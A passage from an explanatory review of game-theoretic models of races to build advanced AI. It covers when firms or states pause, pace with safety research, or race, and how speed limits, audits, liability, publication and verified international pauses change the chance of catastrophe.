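The profits from AI before AGI arrives also affect whether rivals race. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if steady development pays better than racing in the meantime. If the fastest developer wins most of the customers, restraint is harder to sustain, and a country may race for the interim profits alone.

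A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. It models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the model, both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game worsens the rivalry, as does adding surprise weapons or the option of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

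Even in the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI always arrives eventually and neither country can choose to halt, so the model cannot show that a ban would fail. It can help a government decide whether an agreement to go slower would last.

### A pause as one of the choices

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence. The algebra is simple enough to check by hand, so the affiliation is a reason to look closely at the assumptions more than at the algebra.

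A state that wins the race safely gets 1. The result then depends on four quantities:

- The **capability gap** is how far one state, the frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the laggard.
- The **winner's advantage** runs from 0 to 1. At 1 a state that loses safely gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The **cost of lost control** is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
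- **Uncertainty** determines how far luck can make up for a gap in capability.

A state that pauses is perfectly safe. A state that races gains some speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses for fear of a catastrophe, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

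The table shows how harmful losing control has to be for each world to occur, calculated from the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix. The winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low (0.1). In the second column, the frontrunner leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that the laggard can gain by racing.

| World | Two equal states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
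| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Two equal states will race if they think losing control would be only about as bad as winning is good. If they think it would be five times as bad and they trust each other, they will pause. If they think it would be ten times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. A state with a clear lead can pause first without having to trust its rival. The laggard then becomes the obstacle, because it will stop only if it fears a catastrophe more than the frontrunner does.

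Between equally matched rivals, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 makes a joint pause stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations someone always wins. It works more like luck, because a burst of speed is worth less when chance decides more of the race.

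The result also depends on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers that asked about several different kinds of bad outcome. The same number determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so less dangerous racing is also slower. For two equal states, a joint pause is stable only if the cost is at least 2.9 when the risk is 5%, but a cost of 0.6 is enough when the risk is 30%.

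The most questionable assumption is that even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race and enjoys a safe superintelligence. A state that pauses while an equal rival races also keeps an 18% chance of winning. The "moratorium" is therefore a slower and perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, which makes pausing look better than a real halt would be. If a joint halt instead left each state with a status quo worth half as much as a safe win, and a state racing alone was certain to reach superintelligence, a joint halt between equals would be stable only at a cost above 2.3, not 1.6. That would still be a modest requirement for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody, so this change weakens the case for a moratorium without defeating it.

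Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now. They expect that room to grow as governments and the public come to see losing control of AI as a greater harm, and they cite polls and official statements about AI risk as support.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models the pacing that Amodei and others were calling for. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

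Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold for AI capability. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

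This example measures time in years. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 for each unit of its own capability and shrink by 0.2 for each unit of its rival's, so they grow at 0.3 a year if both firms race. Safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), and the firms discount future profits at 0.4 a year. They start level with each other, exactly at the safety threshold.

If both firms keep pace with safety, they advance at half speed, face no danger, and their profits grow at a rate of 0.15 a year. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1 ÷ (0.4 − 0.15), or 4 times its starting annual profit.

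If both race, profits grow twice as fast but the firms may lose everything. If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant *h* a year above the threshold, racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.4 − 0.3 + *h*). With a hazard of 0.15 (about a 14% chance of disaster in a year), this also comes to 4. It is 6.7 with a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 with a hazard of 0.2.

So the firms are jointly better off racing below 0.15 and pacing above it. But this compares outcomes that the firms would have to choose together, and each firm chooses alone. The full equilibrium condition has a second cutoff, which in this case is 0.25:

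| Hazard a year | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing. Lasting joint pacing is not stable |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing. Permanent racing is not stable |

At low risk, pacing breaks down because either firm can abandon it. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, so it has no reason to accept less than a joint race would give it.

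The middle region arises because a firm loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows down alone gives up 0.5 of profit growth for each unit of capability it forgoes. When both slow down, each gives up only 0.3, because its rival's slowdown returns 0.2. Both firms would prefer to pace in this region, but they race if each expects the other to. Above 0.25, the danger is so great that a firm with a lead would rather pause at the threshold, even if its rival catches up in the meantime.

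Pacing is less attractive when it starts late. If both firms are already above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause, but their profits don't grow. With a hazard of 0.2, a joint pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about seven months. If it would take longer, the firms do better by continuing to race, even though they expect the race to end in disaster. These firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and as Fudenberg and Koh note, firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to hold back.

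Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* rose to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.06 and 0.10.

Complacency could slow safety research, which would make pacing less valuable. It could therefore restart a race, as well as leave people unprepared for one. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research in advance, so nobody in their model relaxes after agreeing to slow down. Suppose people did, and *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Pacing would then be worth 3.2. With a hazard of 0.2, racing would still be worth 3.3, so a slowdown that had been stable would break down.

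### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it. Rivals see a model's capability only on release, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create danger.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race until its rival finds out. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing. A longer delay in detection gives the cheat a bigger lead and makes the threat of a race a weaker deterrent.

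In the worked case, if the hazard is 0.2, pacing remains possible with a delay of up to about two and a half years. If the hazard is 0.16, barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, the limit is only about five months. Below 0.15, even prompt release won't help, and above 0.25, no delay rules out pacing. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is between 0.15 and 0.25.

This supports the first step of Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators work inside each company. Fudenberg and Koh say METR, which tests advanced AI models, could report on progress before release. But the assumption that unreleased AI models are harmless is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. If hidden AI models are dangerous too, a secret race is worse for the public than the theoretical model suggests, though the cheating firm would also have more to fear from it.

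More openness does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart. Stopping removes any further danger, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, both may race until disaster.

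In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. The firms always race to disaster if trust is low, but may stop immediately or race for ever if it is moderate. At moderate trust, slightly faster detection can be worse than no improvement, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

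Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge about rivals was dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps, because the two models differ in what is learned and when. Armstrong's teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice, so a close rival is a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. For a limit on AI, knowing whether a rival is still complying is more useful than knowing exactly how good its models are.

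### Why the models differ about a moratorium

In all four models, selfish competitors hold back when the shared danger is large enough compared with what each would gain by getting ahead, so rivalry alone does not make a reckless race inevitable. In the three later models, a race and mutual restraint are both stable under some conditions, and which one occurs depends on what the competitors expect of each other. This is the trust game that Katzke and Futerman describe. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in. If they meant it, they have the preferences of players in a trust game.

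The models disagree about whether a fiercer rivalry makes restraint harder. Greater enmity always increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a larger winner's advantage encourages racing in Roussel and colleagues'. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the less they gain by advancing together, so joint pacing becomes stable at a lower level of danger. If the harm from a rival's progress rose from 0.2 to 0.3 in the worked case, that level would fall from 0.15 to 0.10. The upper cutoff, which determines whether a race can persist, would stay at 0.25.

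The models differ on a moratorium largely because of what each one allows. Armstrong's teams can make AI completely safe by going slower, so they don't need to stop. They also never regard a disaster as worse than total defeat by a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit, which is the main reason their states are willing to pause. If the harm from losing control were set to 0 in their model, two equal states that both feared total defeat would race. Abraham and colleagues don't include the option to halt.

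In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause but have no reason to stop permanently, because safety research keeps advancing and makes further development safe. If safety research made no progress, staying at the threshold would mean halting permanently. In the worked example, both firms would then prefer to stop only if the hazard was above 0.3, or about a 26% chance of disaster in a year. That is twice the hazard at which they would agree to pace. A permanent ban is therefore harder to justify to a company than a slowdown, unless the company also counts the lives it would be risking.

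## Models of what different safety policies do to a race

A government can make a race safer by weakening competitors' reasons to speed up, or by lowering the danger at any given speed. If it only lowers the danger, competitors remain as keen to race as before and may give up some of the added safety to go faster.

### Two reasons to go too fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares several policies within one model. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. Each company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it in fixed proportions among research on more capable AI, safety research and serving customers.

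In the model, the danger comes partly from using powerful AI and partly from training stronger AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Slowing down gives a company more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. If safety research achieved nothing, nobody would want to slow down.

Two things make each company go faster than the three companies would choose together. One is a contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes before its rivals. If all three finished a month earlier, nobody's chances would improve, so the group gains nothing by racing for the prize. The other is the "hazard externality". A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss and so ignores two thirds of the damage its speed might do.

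With Gan's numbers, finishing a month sooner raises a company's expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives earlier and by another 2.5% because the company is more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Because the company counts only a third of the danger, a month's delay is worthwhile to it only if the delay removes three times that much, or about 8.3 percentage points of monthly risk, added up over the whole period. The three companies acting together would accept a month's delay that removed just 0.25 points.

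Gan also works out what happens if only one of the two forces is present. Each cell shows how much of its computing power a company puts into capability research, and the resulting chance of catastrophe:

| | Speed helps to win the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company counts only its own loss** | 50% research, 75% risk | 0.33% research, 12% risk |
| **Each company counts everyone's loss** | 3.1% research, 33% risk | 0.06% research, 5.8% risk |

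The contest and the companies' disregard for one another's losses each make the other more dangerous. Ending the contest cuts the risk by 63 points if companies ignore one another's losses, but by only 27 points if they take those losses into account. Averaged over the two orders in which these forces can be removed, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference between the race and full cooperation. A binding deal to share the prize equally, whoever won, would move the companies from the left-hand column to the right.

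### A speed limit for every company

A common rule on research moves the companies from the top left-hand cell to the bottom right. Racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that would be best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance is 5.8%. The rule removes the incentive to race, because a company that follows it cannot get ahead and need not fear that others will.

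The rule cuts capability research from half of a company's computing power to 0.06%, which nearly halts it at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06% is more than all the computing power the company had at the start.

The companies in Gan's model ignore what customers would lose by waiting nearly six years. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best possible result is a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe. More than half of the benefit therefore depends on waiting longer than a year.

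All these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would put half their computing power into research. The model can therefore show what different rules would do if real companies raced this fast, but not whether they do. It comes from a working paper, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, then checked the output himself.

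If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, a common rule has less risk to remove but still helps, lowering the risk to 3.8%. A racing company demands a cut in danger 6.9 times as large as the group would, down from 33 times. The contest accounts for 44% of the difference in risk, down from 65%, so ignoring other companies' losses becomes the bigger problem.

The model doesn't fit the assumed race if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the danger is then too small to keep the companies at 50% research even with no prize for speed. This limitation is important since surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

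The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because moving faster then greatly reduces the companies' exposure to danger. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from nine to 18 months, so much of that range is too short for the model as Gan set it up. With a takeoff of nine or 12 months and the same strength of contest, the companies race as fast as the model allows, so the 50% research share no longer holds. Their risk is still much higher than under a common rule, at 77% to 79% compared with 8% to 10%.

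### One company slows down

If only one company adopts the 0.06% limit, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three adopted the limit. If one company alone cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas a rule holding all three to that level would lower it to 52%.

When one company slows down, its rivals may even speed up. With three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is less than that, the others speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so the baseline doesn't show which response is more likely.

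Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. A firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed can lead its competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. All the firms, including the one that committed first, may end up better off.

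That argument depends largely on the commitment being credible. At the cooperative pace, each of Gan's companies would gain by speeding up again, so an ordinary promise would not last. A credible commitment has to be hard to reverse, for example because the law or a contract enforces it.

### More safety work without a speed limit

In Gan's model, when a government requires every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power but sets no speed limit, the companies respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 53.6%. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4.1%.

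Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for customers. The companies in Gan's model can do this because customer revenue doesn't affect their choices. A real company would probably speed up less, so the rule might work better than it does in the model.

Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If it became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would raise their research share to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. They would trade about a quarter of the safety gain for speed, which is a form of risk compensation. Subsidies for safety research could have this side effect unless the government also limited speed.

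Better safety research does not always end a race, even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it makes restraint easier to sustain. If the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, a race can persist no matter how close the pace of safety research comes to the maximum speed of development.

Gan applies his result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can help only by making the companies do more or better safety work.

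This result follows partly from the design of Gan's model, in which companies choose their speed once and cannot react to what an auditor finds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, prompt news of a rival's progress can keep two firms to a slower pace, so audits might help companies trust a promise to slow down. But the Accord contains no such promise and does not require the companies to publish the audit results. An auditor with the power to hold back an AI model would have a different effect, because that power would amount to a speed limit.

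### Publishing everything

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published its capability research immediately, they would all slow down to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone ordering them to. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each discovery would also bring the finish and the danger closer for everyone in the same proportion. A company deciding how much research to do would therefore weigh the benefits against the danger just as the whole group would.

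Gan says that real open-source releases fall short of this. A company that publishes late has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private can race on that research. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can use whatever the company publishes. This omission is serious for a government worried about China, because full publication would give away the lead that many Americans want to protect.

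A company can reveal how advanced its AI is without publishing how it works. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this kind of disclosure eases the race if it shows that rivals are far apart and intensifies it if it shows that they are close.

### Fewer competitors, or richer ones

In Gan's model, adding competitors makes each company race harder, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total loss. With two companies, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and carries a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five, the companies race as fast as the model allows, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the danger at a given speed. If each additional company adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

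Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms in a more divided industry shift resources from safety to speed. In their model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

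The number of firms also determines whether limiting their resources makes AGI safer. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous if there are many firms, but a few firms may use enough of the extra resources for safety that AGI is less dangerous when it arrives. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms, by leaving them with fewer resources for safety. One way to limit those resources would be through compute prices, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study alongside safety subsidies in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

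Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, which reduce the number of competitors, can help in some circumstances. A public AGI project can also help if it puts safety ahead of speed. It adds a competitor, but a cautious one that encourages private firms to be more careful. Neither result settles whether a government should want fewer companies. Gan's model, for example, has no prices, so it can't show what customers would pay for a safer monopoly.

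### When penalties help and when they go too far

A penalty is useful only if companies would otherwise take risks that leave them all worse off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) works out when that happens. In its model, developers compete in races and gradually copy whichever approach earns the most. Those who take safety precautions pay for them and move at normal speed, while those who skip them move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings.

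In a short race where the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way, if carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, two careless developers reach the prize in two thirds of the time. They therefore do better than two careful ones unless the chance of a setback is above 33%. But a careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize, so carelessness is tempting at much higher levels of risk, and the careful approach spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78%.

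Regulation helps when the risk of disaster from careless development is between 33% and 78%. In that range, everyone would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33%, forcing them to be careful delays useful AI. The range in which regulation helps grows if more than two developers race, because a single careless developer can win.

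Yet the penalty in the model hardly matters in a short race. A developer caught being careless loses only that round's earnings, which are tiny compared with the final prize. The chance of being caught affects neither the 33% nor the 78%. By the same logic, a fine on this year's revenue would not restrain a company that expected to dominate the market next year. An effective penalty would have to put the prize at risk, for instance by barring the company from selling what it built.

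In a long race the same penalty can be too strong. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs used in this example. Each round, two developers share a market worth 4 points, and being careful reduces a developer's payoff by 1 point. A careless developer is again 1.5 times as fast, with a 10% chance of a setback and a 60% chance of being found out in any round. The final prize is too distant to matter.

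Two careful developers earn 1 point each per round, while two careless ones would earn about 1.15 each. But if only one is careless, it earns 0.86. So both stay careful, although they would do better if they took the risk together. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking when the goal is far away.

That conclusion should be applied carefully to catastrophic risks. The payoffs cover only the developers, and the most a developer can lose is its own winnings. Han and colleagues get the same results when the developers share a setback, but they still leave out harm to people outside the race. If the public would also suffer, rules are worth having at much lower levels of risk.

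Cimpeanu and colleagues add that developers are careless less often when a few of them have many connections and the rest have few. A government might then need to regulate only the best-connected developers. These results come from simulations in which up to about 1,000 developers copy their neighbours, and they may not apply to the handful of companies building the most advanced AI.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does to others. If it worked perfectly, Gan's companies would each take everyone's losses into account, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% even though the contest continued. One objection is that nobody can sue after an extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers that the same fault in an AI could cause either a smaller disaster or an extinction, and a company can't know in advance which, so the fear of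 paying for a smaller disaster could also deter it from risking extinction.

### When a foreign rival keeps racing

A common rule within one country looks much less effective once there is a rival abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country with a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

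The 0.06% research limit would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months. If the leader has to stay ahead, its best fixed research share is 2.5%. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is then 57%, compared with 80% in an all-out race. With 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance is 41%.

Some safety rules backfire under this pressure. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk that a company may create each month, for example 1%. In Gan's model, a monthly cap lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the danger to the world from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most powerful, so the follower catches up and two very dangerous projects run at the same time. A rule that makes researchers use older AI models in their work has the same flaw and raises the world's risk to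 87%.

Slowing down early works better. If the leader stops capability research for the first 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why a company can recover from an early delay. After a year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original research schedule a year late with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would have needed originally, and use much of the rest for safety.

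In that second model, which leaves out rivals, a company that starts with safety research can keep to both a monthly risk cap and a 12-month limit on delay. Its total risk is 8%, and its customers lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. But no strategy would meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. A regulator would also have to measure the risk itself to enforce the cap, whereas to enforce a pause it would only need to check what the computers were doing.

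A leader can also gain time by protecting its research or restricting the follower's access to chips. Halving the speed at which the leader's discoveries spread adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Both measures give the leader more room to slow down if it chooses to, but neither makes the follower less eager to race.

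Most of these benefits depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by some defensive action. If it can't, the follower continues to the same dangerous level, and the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

### A verified pause between countries

A 12-month pause by both countries is barely safer than one by the leader alone, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. But only a joint pause can safely last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. If the first country to finish can't remove the danger from the other's AI, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

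Inspection makes a joint pause worth keeping. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points from mutual restraint, 1 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't discover in time. If the rival does discover it in time, it resumes work and the country that cheated gets 1. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country can expect about 2.5 points from cheating, the same as from complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

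The inspectors' job gets harder as the pause goes on. Neither country's AI improves, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheated could catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to work faster to find a secret project in time, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth from 18.9 months into the pause.

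Halving the cost of inspection lets the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. An agreement that commits both countries to the leader's level of safety research, with verification, can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. A cap on data-centre capacity, as one signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence proposed, would therefore slow research and could also stop a pause from becoming harder to police.

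The dates are sensitive to the values Gan gives to survival and control, and he says no evidence guides those values, so the dates are not forecasts. If he uses the risks from his own scenario, the leader at first prefers waiting to rejoining a race that would probably end in disaster. Its threat to resume work is therefore not believable at first, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the threat is believable, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

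Verification might also make the end of a race less stable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race while AGI is in development but adds instability in the final stage, when one side could break out.

### The policies side by side

The percentages come from Gan's baseline scenarios. The first figure in each pair is for an unrestricted race among three companies or between two countries.

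| Policy | Effect on speed | Effect on risk | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on research | Takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, or 30 if delay is capped at a year | 75% to 5.8%, or 47% with the cap | Every company complies and there is no foreign rival |
| Restraint by one company | Rivals cut research from 50% to 35% | 75% to 57% | The prize is large enough for rivals to slow down |
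| A quarter of computing power for safety | Research rises from 50% to 75% | 75% to 53.6% | Companies ignore revenue from customers |
| Audits without a speed limit | None | Falls only if safety work improves | Companies can't use audits to check on one another |
| Immediate publication of all research | Slows to the pace of a common limit | As low as under a common limit | No private research and no foreign rival |
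| Disclosure of rivals' progress | Less competition if they are far apart, more if they are close | Usually falls | Luck affects who wins |
| Two companies instead of three | Takeoff lasts 28 months instead of 18 | 75% to 53% | The number of companies doesn't change the danger at a given speed |
| More resources for each company | Faster | Falls with few companies, rises with many | Companies divide resources between speed and safety |
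| Loss of current earnings for carelessness | Little effect in a short race, slower in a long one | Little change in a short race, lower in a long one | Only developers' gains and losses count |
| Perfect liability | Research falls from 50% to 3.1% | 75% to 33% | Companies expect to pay for all the harm they risk |
| Monthly risk cap in one country | Slows the leader late in the race | World risk rises from 80% to 97% | The foreign rival keeps racing |
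| Verified 24-month pause by two countries | Capability research stops, then resumes | 80% to 7% | Inspection stays affordable and the first to finish removes the other's danger |

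## Models of how protection can make developers less careful

In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by moving faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit, but they still end up safer. Other theorists have found conditions under which a safety measure leaves everyone in more danger.

States and companies in these models judge the danger correctly and take less care because doing so benefits them. The results therefore do not show that any government or developer has become complacent. Behavioural studies would have to test whether real people respond to safeguards in this way.

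### Safer technology, riskier use

If engineers halve the danger of each deployment of a military AI system, the total danger falls unless the state at least doubles its deployments. But the state can also switch to a more powerful version that it had avoided as too dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which this happens. Two states compete for a strategic advantage, which goes to the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every round, it decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and it may move up a level before the next round.

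A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has only one version, which is risky. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. If there is a disaster, both states lose 1 point. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses a fraction of a point, which measures the enmity between them.

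Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the laggard waits, the leader may win in the meantime, or reach level 3 and win for certain. Deploying now is dangerous but may be the laggard's best chance. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so it would have less reason to take that risk.

The gamble is worth taking only if the laggard sees losing as a very bad outcome and is close enough behind that its crude version has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise, it waits. If the laggard does gamble, the leader may hurry too, because a quick victory would end the race before the laggard caused a disaster.

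Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states cut their precautions when they learn that the race is close. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, a close race between bitter enemies can be safer than one in which a capable state lags behind. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing the enmity, or persuading both states not to deploy, may work better than having other countries help the laggard catch up.

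Suppose safety research halves the danger of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. The table applies the model's rules to the numbers in Stafford and colleagues' example, starting with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and each state has a one in four chance of moving up a level after each round. Where more than one equilibrium is possible, the table gives the safest.

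| Enmity | Danger of deploying the most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22%, cut to 11% | Rises from 3.7% to 11.8% |
| 0.3 | 18%, cut to 9% | Rises from 9.4% to 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 16%, cut to 8% | Falls from 17.1% to 8.6% |
| 0.6 | 22%, cut to 11% | Falls from 23.5% to 11.8% |

In the first row, neither state uses its most powerful version at the start. The leader waits to learn more, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. Once the danger falls to 11%, both immediately deploy the most powerful versions they have, and the chance of disaster triples. Even cutting the danger to 5% would leave the overall chance of disaster at about 5%, still above where it started.

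In the second row, the states start out less cautious, and losing that caution almost exactly cancels the benefit of safer technology. In the last two rows, both states are already deploying the most powerful versions they have, so they have no caution left to lose, and halving the danger halves the overall risk.

Safety improvements are therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to field them while the risk was still substantial. Researchers could sometimes do more good by waiting to share their work until it greatly reduces the danger, or by making less powerful systems safer so that states choose those.

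This kind of risk compensation counts against partial safety measures but not against a binding limit. If an enforceable rule stopped both states from deploying their most powerful versions, the chance of disaster in the first row would stay at 3.7% after the improvement. A weak limit that required a few extra tests but left states free to deploy would work like the safety improvement in the table, so it could raise the chance of disaster. A limit that bound only one state might also turn that state into a desperate laggard, although it would then have to break the limit to gamble.

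The model gives less support to a halt on research. In the model, states become safe by learning more, so a permanent halt below level 3 would leave them with a technology they had not mastered. Stafford and colleagues get largely similar results both when no level of knowledge is completely safe and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

### Leaving safety to the next company

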